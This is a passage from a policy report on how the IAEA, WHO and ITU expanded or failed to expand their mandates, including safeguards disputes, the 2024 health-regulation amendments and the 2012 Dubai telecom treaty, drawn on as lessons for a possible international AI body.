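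Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reads the mandate more narrowly. He argues that a comprehensive agreement authorizes the agency to verify that a state has not diverted the material it declared. In his reading, the "right and obligation" in paragraph 2 applies "in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, which set out specific procedures and give the agency no general licence to investigate. He also argues that the board cannot expand a treaty between the agency and a state by adopting its own interpretation.

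Rockwood has the stronger argument about the text. Paragraph 2 covers all material, and a special inspection would be of little use if inspectors could never question a declaration. But the rejected proposal supports her case less than she suggests, because refusing to write in a limit is not the same as granting a power to search. Joyner's point about the board is also fair, since its 35 members can settle the meaning of an agreement signed by a state that has no seat.

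The disagreement has less practical effect on countries without a protocol than it might seem. For these countries, the IAEA reports only that declared material remains in peaceful use, because it lacks the tools to give credible assurance about undeclared work. It can still study satellite images, ask questions and, in a serious case, demand a special inspection.

The board settled the immediate dispute without ruling on the legal theory. In September 2013 it took note of an 11-page report on the concept, but several members wanted more detail. The secretariat held six technical meetings between January and July 2014 and produced a much longer account, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the secretariat promised that the concept would bring no "additional rights or obligations" and no new interpretation of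 existing ones, and confirmed that measures from the Additional Protocol would apply only where a protocol was in force.

The board took note of this document in September 2014, meaning that it acknowledged the document without approving or rejecting it. Russia therefore did not get the approval vote it had asked for, and the secretariat did not get an endorsement, but the critics got written limits that they could quote later. The agency kept using individual plans in the 53 countries that already had them and prepared to write more. Hibbs found Russia still pressing its concerns that autumn. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* supported the concept and asked for further information as it developed.

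### Nuclear security

The IAEA's clearest move into a new subject is nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material and plants from thieves and saboteurs. Article IX of the Statute requires the agency to guard material in its own stores against theft and sabotage, but the Statute gives it no role in guarding material held by others. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) concludes that the security programme has no statutory mandate.

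The IAEA's nuclear security work began as an offshoot of safeguards. During the 1970s the agency realized that counting nuclear material was not enough if somebody could steal it, and in 1980 states agreed on a convention on physical protection. Smuggling after the collapse of the Soviet Union increased demand for the agency's security work. After the attacks of September 2001, the board approved a plan of work against nuclear terrorism and, in 2002, set up a Nuclear Security Fund that depends on voluntary contributions. Multi-year plans have followed, and the General Conference discussed the 2026 to 2029 plan in September 2025.

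The programme now covers much more than the physical protection of nuclear sites and material. In its 2025 resolution on nuclear security, the conference addressed computer attacks, disloyal employees, the tracing of smuggled material and help for countries that host major public events. It also asked the staff to study how AI could improve nuclear security. The agency opened a training centre for this work at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, in 2023, and has been seeking long-term funding for it.

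Many developing countries resisted the growth of this programme. Hibbs attributes the limited support partly to the fact that many states felt the danger was less acute than a reactor accident or a secret bomb programme. Money was probably also a concern, since the 2025 resolution warns that security measures must not undermine the priorities of the agency's technical aid. States agreed to strengthen the 1980 convention in 2005, but the amendment did not take effect until 2016, fifteen years after the attacks that prompted it.

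A state can still decline nearly all of this. The agency's security guidance has no legal force, governments use it "at their national discretion", and advisers come only by invitation. In one paragraph, the conference supports help with certain Security Council obligations only where requests fall within the agency's "statutory responsibilities". The limit is odd because the Statute never mentions the programme, and it suggests that members were content to leave the question of authority open as long as the work stayed voluntary.

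### The safety powers that states refused

The IAEA's Statute covers safety but not security, yet states have repeatedly refused to let the agency enforce safety standards. The founders expected inspectors to check compliance with these standards much as they checked nuclear material. From the 1960s, agency staff tried to make the standards legally binding, but Hibbs reports that the board has never agreed. The agency gave up the plan for safety inspections in the 1970s because it had no treaty obligations to enforce.

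Nuclear accidents helped the agency to expand, but only to a limited extent. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the Soviet Union was in a weak position to object, and states concluded new conventions on nuclear accidents and safety. The agency became the secretariat of the main safety convention, but the convention's parties gave it no power to make rules or verify compliance. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency's secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. In 2025 the General Conference was still encouraging members to host reviews "on a voluntary basis".

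Hibbs gives some reasonable arguments for this resistance. A binding minimum might be harder to improve later, and an international regulator could make it less clear that each government is responsible for the plants on its territory. These arguments would also apply to an AI body with powers to license or inspect models. A major accident may therefore not be enough to produce an international regulator, even when the treaty already covers the subject.

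Voluntary reviews can still put pressure on a government. Countries that sell reactors now urge first-time buyers to host a review, and if a government refuses, its public may suspect that it has something to hide. War has also made the agency's safety work more political. The agency has stationed experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants at the country's request, and in 2025 the General Conference called for unauthorized military personnel to leave the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant. The assistance fits easily within the Statute. The call for troops to leave is very different from a technical standard, but the member states adopted it themselves.

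### The bargain over money

Stronger safeguards also cost more, and most members joined the IAEA for technical cooperation, not to be inspected. This cooperation includes help with medicine, agriculture and energy planning. Soon after the NPT greatly increased the agency's inspection work, countries with and without advanced nuclear industries agreed to link growth in the safeguards and technical cooperation budgets.

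Hibbs's figures show how both sides gained:

| | Safeguards budget | Technical Cooperation Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | $1.2 million | About $5 million |
| 1994 | About $100 million | About $50 million |
| 2017 | €135 million | €90 million |

The fund was about four times as large as the safeguards budget in 1970 and half as large by 1994. Although the two grew at different rates, the link between them meant that states wanting more inspection also had to pay for more aid. Some participants regarded this as a cynical compromise. Aid went to 20 percent of states in 1980 and nearly all of them in 1990, and the poorest members complained that most of it went to countries already better off.

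The aid was in the Statute from the start, so its growth alone is not mission creep. But the bargain shows why a body with one demanding task may struggle to stay small. Governments that gain little from the task will ask for something else in return, and cutting that extra work later would break the deal that supports the inspections.

### Could a state say no?

The steps differ in how much choice they left to a government that disagreed.

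| Step | Kind of growth | Route | Could one state refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreements, from 1971 | Deepening | Formal | Yes, by staying out of the NPT |
| Board decisions, 1991–93 | Deepening | Informal | Not if it had a comprehensive agreement |
| Sampling, satellite images and whole-country analysis, from 1995 | Deepening | Informal | It could obstruct sampling, but not the analysis |
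| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Deepening | Formal | Yes, by not concluding one |
| State-level concept | Deepening, if it is growth at all | Informal | It could contest visits, but not the analysis |
| Nuclear security programme | Widening | Informal | Yes, since guidance and visits are voluntary |
| Security convention of 1980 and its amendment | Widening | Formal | Yes, by not joining |
| Safety conventions after Chernobyl | Slight deepening | Formal | Yes, by not joining |
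| Binding safety standards and compulsory reviews | Attempted deepening | Never adopted | States blocked them collectively |

Rockwood would exclude the board decisions from this list because she thinks they confirmed a power the agency already had. Even with them included, only nuclear security took the IAEA into a new subject. This history gives limited support to a government's fear that an AI body would expand into speech or industrial policy. It gives more support to the fear of losing the power to refuse, because the board reinterpreted agreements that states could not easily leave.

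The Additional Protocol has remained legally optional. As Hiroshima for Peace records, the General Conference described concluding one as "the sovereign decision of any State" in 2021, though some suppliers of nuclear goods require it as a condition of trade. Judging by the European Union's figures, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force at the end of 2025, and Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026. The agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138 and was still evaluating the other 63. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India also have protocols, but according to NTI (2021), an American group that works on nuclear dangers, these vary significantly from the model, so the states with the most nuclear weapons have accepted the least inspection.

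### Iran since 2021

Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in 2016 as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers, but never ratified it. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then told the agency that it would stop applying the protocol from 23 February 2021, according to a timeline by the American television station KVIA. Iran remained bound by its comprehensive agreement, in force since 1974, and inspectors continued to visit its declared sites.

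On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA (2025)). A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi then said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

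Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors have not entered the sites bombed in 2025 since the attacks, and they cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

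Iran's ambassador told the board that blaming Tehran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under attack or threat while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026). The European Union responds that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The EU's legal position is stronger, but it has not gotten inspectors into the sites.

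The board's finding may not have caused the attack a day later. But the sequence is close to what Russia had feared in 2012, and other governments will have noticed it. A state asked to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres may worry more about what a hostile government could do with the inspectors' findings than about the inspectorate taking up new subjects.

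## How did the WHO's health regulations grow from six diseases to any emergency?

The WHO has had a broad mandate from the start. Its constitution, in force since 1948, makes its goal the highest possible level of health for all peoples and counts mental and social well-being as part of health, so nearly any subject with a medical side fits. The WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, an update from its assembly of May 2026, lists new resolutions on stroke, precision medicine and the remote reading of medical scans. The WHO's AIDS programme needed no new legal authority either, although the World Court once ruled that a question about nuclear weapons was outside the organization's field.

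The International Health Regulations are much narrower than the WHO's overall mandate. They are binding rules on the international spread of disease, one of five subjects on which the WHO's constitution lets its assembly make regulations. Because they began with a closed list of diseases, they are a closer parallel to a catastrophe-only AI body than the WHO as a whole is.

### A list that got shorter

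The first version, the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951, replaced a patchwork of older quarantine treaties. It covered six diseases (cholera, plague, smallpox, yellow fever, typhus and relapsing fever) and required governments to report outbreaks. The rules also limited what a port could demand of ships and travellers, because trading countries feared needless quarantine as well as infection.

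The assembly revised and renamed the rules in 1969. *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that the 1969 version covered six diseases and that amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to three: cholera, plague and yellow fever. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1981.

After thirty years the Regulations were narrower than at the start, and less useful. Doctors identified Ebola in 1976 and AIDS in 1981, but the Regulations did not require governments to report either. Governments did not reliably report the three listed diseases, because doing so could cost them trade. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries turned away its food exports. The assembly called for a full revision in 1995, but the work went slowly for years until a new disease made it urgent.

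### What SARS changed

SARS, a severe lung infection caused by a new coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. It was not on the Regulations' list of diseases, and China disclosed little about it for months. WHO staff learned of it partly through rumours and news reports. In March 2003 they issued a global alert, and in April they advised people to postpone trips to Hong Kong, Guangdong and then Toronto. The Regulations gave them no such power. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its advice on Toronto within about a week.

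The secretariat made this expansion informally under a forceful director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, but the members endorsed it almost at once. In May 2003 the assembly asked the director-general to take unofficial reports into account and to alert the world when necessary. Two years later it adopted new Regulations, which made both practices part of binding law and took effect in June 2007.

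The 2005 version dropped the closed list. It defines a disease as any illness or medical condition that could significantly harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so it covers harm from chemical leaks, radiation and deliberate attacks. If a report concerns radiation, the WHO must pass it to the IAEA. The new definition greatly widened the regulations, but it is hard to see what else would have worked, because nobody can list a disease that does not exist yet. An AI treaty that named particular models or techniques would go out of date in the same way.

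### How the 2005 system works

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) reprints the Regulations with the latest changes marked, and most of the machinery in it dates from 2005. A government begins with the decision instrument, a flow chart for judging whether to report an event. Smallpox, polio from wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza and SARS always count. For other events, officials answer four questions:

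- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely to spread across borders?
- Is it likely to lead other countries to restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Suppose a hospital admits nine people with a pneumonia that no test can identify, and two of them are nurses. The unknown cause makes the event unusual, and infections among health workers are a listed sign of serious impact, so the government has to report even if it knows of no case abroad.

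WHO staff need not wait for that report. They may use unofficial sources, but they must ask the government concerned to verify the information before acting on it. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and any information it has. The WHO then offers help, which can include a visit by experts. The government may refuse the offer, but if it does and the danger is great enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries. The WHO has no inspectors with a right to enter a country, so its power to obtain information is far weaker than the IAEA's.

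The director-general then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The affected government and a committee of outside experts give their views, but neither has a veto. In July 2022 the current director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members were against it and six in favour. This gives one official considerable power, since a declaration can reduce a country's tourism and trade.

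After a declaration, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They can cover quarantine, vaccination or border closures, and they lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. A state may go further than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and restricts travel no more than necessary. If its measures seriously disrupt traffic, it must explain them, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider.

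Article 3 also recognizes states' "sovereign right to legislate" on health, though they should uphold the purpose of the Regulations when they do so. A government could not use this clause to excuse hiding an outbreak, because it accepted the duty to report when it joined. But the clause makes it hard to read the Regulations as a source of power over domestic law.

### Travel advice during COVID-19

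Tedros declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020 and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO of measures that significantly interfered with international traffic. By late April, every destination in the world had travel restrictions, according to the UN's tourism agency.

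Some of these restrictions complied with the Regulations, which allow stricter measures for good reasons. By the end of February the WHO had accepted that short restrictions could be justified early in an outbreak. Sixteen specialists in global health law argued in *The Lancet* that many of the early bans were violations, but other lawyers thought governments had more freedom to impose them. No government faced a penalty under the Regulations.

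In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, as the Regulations required. The WHO advised against blanket travel bans, but within days 56 countries had reportedly adopted travel measures aimed at the variant. South Africa suffered for reporting it, much as Peru had suffered thirty years earlier.

The wider scope of the 2005 regulations thus gave the WHO very little power to compel anyone, even in an emergency that almost every government took seriously. Non-binding advice can still influence policy, since officials quote it at home to justify what they want to do. But a government that disliked this advice could ignore it with few consequences, and dozens did so within weeks.

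### How silence binds a state

An amendment to the Regulations binds every party that does not reject it in time, whereas most treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them. A state can also enter a reservation, which exempts it from part of the text, but if a third of the other states object, the assembly can refuse the reservation by majority vote. The United States entered a reservation to the 2005 version, claiming the right to apply it in keeping with American federalism.

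Governments used to have 18 months to reject an amendment to the regulations, and amendments took effect after 24 months. An amendment adopted in 2022 cut these periods to 10 and 12 months for later amendments. According to a European Union decision published by Lexaris, the WHO circulated the next amendments on 19 September 2024. Most governments therefore had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the WHO has treated the amended text as current since 19 September 2025.

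Under this rule, a state that disagrees with an amendment has to refuse it, so a country can become bound by an amendment its parliament never debated. A state that is paying attention can refuse without anyone's permission, and the older text continues to apply to it.

### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, the WHO's members negotiated a new pandemic treaty and changes to the Regulations at the same time, aiming to finish both by the May 2024 assembly. The treaty talks stalled, as *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) describes, but the assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June.

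The amendments created a level of alarm above the ordinary emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". The communicable disease behind it must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid and equitable international action across government and society. Whenever the director-general declares an ordinary emergency, he or she must consider whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Declaring one gives the director-general no new power to give orders, so the recommendations that follow are still only advice.

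The assembly also revised the decision instrument to mention clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan. Each country must now name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. A new committee of all the parties promotes compliance, but it must be "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and may not punish countries.

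Other changes concern money and medicines. In an emergency, the WHO must work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" to vaccines, drugs and equipment, and it can help countries expand production if they ask. States commit to cooperate "subject to applicable law and available resources". A new financial mechanism will seek funds for poorer countries. The WHO can share a manufacturer's technical file with a national regulator only if the manufacturer consents. These provisions take the Regulations further into economic questions, though the duties are too weak to force a company or a finance ministry to do much.

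### The misinformation wording

The first annex to the Regulations lists "core capacities", the things a public health system must be able to do, such as test samples and send specialists to an outbreak. In 2024 the assembly added "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation" to the lists for national governments and for the regional authorities that support local ones. The Regulations legally require each state to "develop, strengthen and maintain" these capacities.

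The requirement to address misinformation and disinformation is vague, because the Regulations neither define the terms nor specify what a state must do. A health ministry could comply by holding regular press conferences and correcting rumours. A government that wanted to make websites delete posts could also cite the annex, although the Regulations require respect for "human rights and fundamental freedoms". The WHO has no authority to remove anything or to order a government to do so. If a state did nothing, the WHO could offer advice and take the dispute to the assembly, but the Regulations provide no penalty.

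Critics objected to the wording at once. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, wrote after the vote that the new rules disrespected Americans' freedom of speech. In July 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" of the kind he saw during the pandemic, according to The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations*.

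The best evidence for this fear comes from before the amendments. In 2020 the WHO began a campaign against what it called an "infodemic" and worked with large internet companies to promote its own information. YouTube banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities, so advice that bound no government became a rule for YouTube's users. Some of that advice rested on mistakes. In March 2020 the WHO wrongly posted as fact that the disease was not airborne, a position it later gave up. None of this depended on the Regulations, so rejecting the amendments would not have prevented it.

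The way countering false information entered the Regulations is also relevant to an AI body. It came in as a supporting task, without anyone having to propose that the WHO regulate speech. Health ministries have to do it to control an outbreak, and put that way it sounds reasonable to most governments.

### Testing the American rejection

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The health department, HHS, published a joint statement by Kennedy and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, along with a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). Some of their claims are much better supported than others.

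| American claim | What the amended Regulations provide | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The WHO could "order global lockdowns" and travel restrictions | Recommendations are non-binding | Wrong |
| Countries must adopt digital health documents | Documents may be digital or non-digital | Wrong |
| New capacities could stifle scientific debate | States must be able to address misinformation, by means they choose | Possible in a country whose government wants it, but not required |
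| The WHO's role in emergencies grows | A new level of emergency and new tasks on access to medicines | Right, though the role is to advise and coordinate |
| The amendments would bind the United States even after it left the WHO | The opt-out rule covers all parties to the Regulations, including non-members | Right |

Kennedy and Rubio understated the amendments' duty on speech. They wrote that the amendments "suggest" new capacities, but states must build them. They also overstated the danger, because the United States could have met that duty without restricting what anyone said, and its constitution would have limited any attempt to go further.

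They also complained that the amendments did too little about political influence and censorship during outbreaks, above all by China. The criticism is fair but conflicts with the rest of their case. To make China disclose an outbreak, the WHO would need stronger powers to demand information and perhaps to inspect, and other countries would have to accept the same powers.

A year earlier, the Biden administration had supported the same text, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* describes. In June 2024 the State Department said the amendments maintained "full respect for sovereignty of individual states", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. The later rejection was still a proper use of the opt-out rule, which does not require a state to give any reasons. The amendments do not apply to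 the United States, but the earlier version of the regulations still does, including the duty to report within 24 hours.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The treaty talks finished a year late, and the assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against it and 11 had abstained. The WHO describes the Agreement as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and 60 must do so before it takes effect.

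Its drafters responded directly to the fear of lockdowns. One clause denies the secretariat, including the director-general, any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to require travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns. The clause is firmer than the Regulations' recognition of countries' right to legislate, because it specifies both the officials it restrains and the acts they may not take. Those officials may still recommend a lockdown, and member governments may still agree on further rules among themselves.

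No country can sign the Agreement yet, because the members postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that share.

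On 22 May 2026 the assembly gave the negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two rival plans, one from African states and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO. They differ on where to keep the samples and data and when a duty to share benefits begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to bargain with each manufacturer.

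Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that countries moved closer on some points at the September session but reached no consensus, even on which pathogens to cover. In November, the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the May 2027 assembly as the target for finalizing the annex.

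The WHO already signs similar contracts for pandemic influenza, under a framework its members adopted in 2011. The annex would extend that practice to other diseases and give the WHO a larger role in the vaccine market. Governments that fear economic regulation have reason to watch the annex closely. But this growth is formal and very slow, and each state can decide whether to join.

### Leaving the WHO

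The United States gave notice on 22 January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and declared its withdrawal complete exactly a year later. In HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, the two secretaries accused the WHO of having "abandoned its core mission" and of obstructing the flow of information about COVID-19. They also blamed "WHO-driven restrictions" for ruining small businesses, although American governors and local officials had ordered the closures. Only the first accusation is about mission creep, while the second is that the WHO did its original job badly.

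The United States may not have legally left the WHO. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, so when Congress approved membership, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that departure is invalid without payment, and puts the unpaid dues at $133 million or more in early 2026. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the assembly moved in May 2026 to suspend American voting rights by 2027.

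Argentina, which announced its own departure in 2025, had reserved no right to leave. In January 2026 Tedros advised that its notice "should not be accepted as effective", according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*. The assembly avoided a ruling in May by taking note of the notice and deciding that no further action was desirable for the time being. The WHO had done much the same when seven Soviet-bloc countries left in 1949 and 1950. It classed them as inactive members, and when they came back a few years later it accepted a fraction of their unpaid dues.

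In practice, the United States and Argentina have left the WHO. ABC Color's *María Neira, candidata española a la OMS, quiere "recuperar" a Argentina* (2026) reported in November that a Spanish candidate to lead the organization hoped to bring both back. A month earlier, the United States, Argentina and Israel had cast the only votes against a UN declaration on preventing pandemics, which 153 countries supported. The declaration was not binding, according to La Nación's *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU* (2026), so their objections now extend well beyond enforceable rules.

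The WHO cannot make either government pay or take part. But by staying away, the United States has given up most of its influence over the pathogen annex, and American drug companies may one day have to sign the resulting contracts to get samples from abroad.

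## Did the ITU try to take over the internet?

In December 2012, at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in Dubai, the United States refused to sign a new telecommunications treaty that it thought would open the way to UN control of the internet, but it stayed in the ITU.

European governments founded the ITU in 1865 to link their telegraph lines, and it became a UN agency in the late 1940s. Its 194 member states use it to divide up the radio spectrum and register satellite orbits, so that their signals do not interfere with one another. Engineers from governments and companies meet in its study groups to write voluntary technical standards. The member states also adopt binding treaties on radio and international telecommunications, and the staff help poorer countries build networks.

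On paper this mandate is very broad. The Dubai treaty, published in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), defines telecommunication as any transmission of "signs, signals, writing, images and sounds" by wire, radio or optical systems, which includes email as well as telegrams. The internet was therefore arguably within the ITU's mandate already, and the dispute was over whether governments would use the organization to take charge of the internet, which other bodies ran.

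### How the internet grew up elsewhere

The US Defense Department funded the research network that became the internet. Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written most of the internet's technical rules. Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists, and participants settle arguments by rough consensus, without national delegations or votes. In the 1980s, European governments and telephone monopolies backed a rival set of rules, which they developed partly through the ITU. Universities and then companies adopted the internet's rules because they were free and already in use, while the rival rules were slow to develop.

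Every internet name and address must be unique, so someone has to keep the master lists. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, has done this since 1998, and worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department until 2016. Many governments saw this, with some justification, as American control of a network the whole world used. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, they accepted a compromise that left ICANN in place. Both sides could later cite the summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda, because it described authority over internet-related public policy as "the sovereign right of States" but also praised the existing arrangements.

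### The telephone treaty of 1988

The treaty up for revision in Dubai was the International Telecommunication Regulations, which ITU members had adopted in Melbourne in 1988. Most countries then had a single telephone company, often state-owned, and much of the treaty concerned how those companies paid one another.

Suppose a caller in Paris paid the French operator $2 for a call to Dakar, and the two operators had agreed on an accounting rate of $1 for the route. The French operator would typically pay half the accounting rate, 50 cents, to Senegal's operator for completing the call. Poorer countries received more calls than they made, so they earned a useful income in foreign currency from these payments.

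The 1988 regulations also allowed "special arrangements", under which companies could run international networks on their own terms. Much early internet traffic crossed borders on lines leased under private contracts of this kind. By 2012 most large operators had moved to commercial contracts for telephone calls as well, and people were making internet calls that earned the receiving country nothing.

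### What Russia and the telephone companies wanted

Russia wanted the treaty to cover the internet. Its November 2012 proposals would have given governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, taking authority from ICANN. They would also have recognized each state's right to regulate the part of the internet on its territory. During the conference, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria and Sudan backed a similar text. It soon leaked, and they withdrew it within days.

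A second proposal came from ETNO, the association of Europe's large telephone companies. ETNO wanted the network that sends internet traffic to pay the network that delivers it, much as the French operator paid Senegal's. A video company in California, which already pays for its own connection, would also have had to pay to reach viewers in Dakar. European governments declined to sponsor the idea, but it appealed to African and Arab states that were losing telephone income.

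The United States campaigned against both proposals. Google collected signatures online, and on 5 December, during the conference, the House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution in favour of an internet free from government control. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, argued that the treaty should not deal with the internet at all. This position also protected American companies and an arrangement that gave Washington a privileged role.

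### Twelve days in Dubai

The conference opened on 3 December with 1,275 proposals from member states, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré of Mali, had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. Mohamed Al Ghanim, a regulator from the United Arab Emirates, chaired it.

The payment proposals were the first to be scaled back. Nine draft provisions on charges and the exchange of traffic were still under negotiation, but some delegations found them too detailed for a treaty of general principles, and one warned that they could distort the market. Delegates agreed to replace them with a resolution asking an ITU study group to look at invoices, fraud and charges under commercial agreements. European operators later took their payment demand to the European Commission, calling it "fair share".

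Network security was harder to settle. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, reports from the plenary minutes that on 11 December the United States, Germany, Poland and Australia tried to limit a draft article on security to physical and technical infrastructure, or to replace "security" with "robustness". Russia and China insisted on "security", so Touré said the draft would use both words.

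Al Ghanim then proposed a sentence saying that the regulations did not deal with content. Sudan objected that content is always in transit on a network. Saudi Arabia worried that "content", which was undefined, could cover the price information that operators send each other. The chair withdrew the sentence, but other governments made clear that they could accept the security article only with the exclusion, so he brought it back the next day with new wording. Iran found this too broad and proposed the text that the conference adopted.

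Late on 12 December the delegates turned to a draft resolution on the internet, which the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim, had offered to Russia and its allies in place of treaty articles. Finland wanted to delete it because it lacked consensus. Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, defended it as harmless and essential to the compromise. With many countries still waiting to speak, Al Ghanim asked for "the feel of the room", had delegations indicate whether they accepted the text, and announced that the majority did. Spain asked whether that had been a vote. He said it had not, and the resolution stayed.

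The talks broke down a day later over a different subject. The preamble already committed states to respecting human rights, and Nigeria, speaking for the African group, asked to add a right of access to telecommunications for states. Cuba had argued earlier that limiting a state's access violated human rights, and both Cuba and Sudan were under American sanctions. The United States replied that human rights belong to individuals. The conference approved the addition by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to IFEX, a network of groups that defend free expression.

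Kramer then announced that the United States would not sign. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) quotes the American statement that the internet had brought enormous benefits in 24 years, "All without UN regulation". It also lists countries that gave similar warnings, including Egypt and Qatar, which nevertheless signed the next day.

### Counting the two camps

The Final Acts contain signatures for 89 states, which confirms the usual count, although Mexico and Uruguay signed subject to approval at home. The figure of 55 refusers comes from the chair, as Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty* reported. It does not cover every country outside the treaty, because only 151 of the 193 states then in the ITU attended.

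The signatories included more than Russia and its allies. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia signed, but so did Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa and Indonesia. Kenya and India did not sign, nor did the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. Touré pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and most of those still offline, while CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints* (2012) observed that the non-signatories carried most of the internet's traffic.

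### The disputed words

The word "internet" does not appear in any of the treaty's 14 articles. The arguments are about four short passages:

| Passage | Wording | What critics feared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 1, on scope | The regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications" | Nobody defined content |
| Article 6, on security (5A in the drafts) | States "shall individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks | Governments could cite security to justify surveillance |
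| Article 7, on unsolicited bulk messages (5B in the drafts) | States "should endeavour to take necessary measures" against their spread | Filtering spam means reading messages |
| Resolution 3, on the internet (not binding) | The ITU is to play "an active and constructive role" in broadband and internet governance | The staff would treat it as a mandate |

The security article's stated purpose is to use networks effectively and avoid "technical harm" to them. Malcolm Johnson, then head of the ITU's standards bureau, told an industry meeting that the article covered only technical protection and was subject to the content exclusion, according to the Asia Internet Coalition's *Policy Paper on World Conference on International Telecommunications WCIT 12* (2013). This is the natural reading, but harmful software is also technical harm, and searching for it can involve inspecting what people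 send.

The article on bulk messages fits less easily with the exclusion. Sweden told the conference that it could not see how the article would apply without looking at the content of messages, and the United States agreed. But a network can catch some spam without reading it, for example by blocking an address that sends a million messages in an hour. Read together, the two provisions encourage only that kind of measure. An ordinary spam filter, which examines the words, would need a legal basis in national law.

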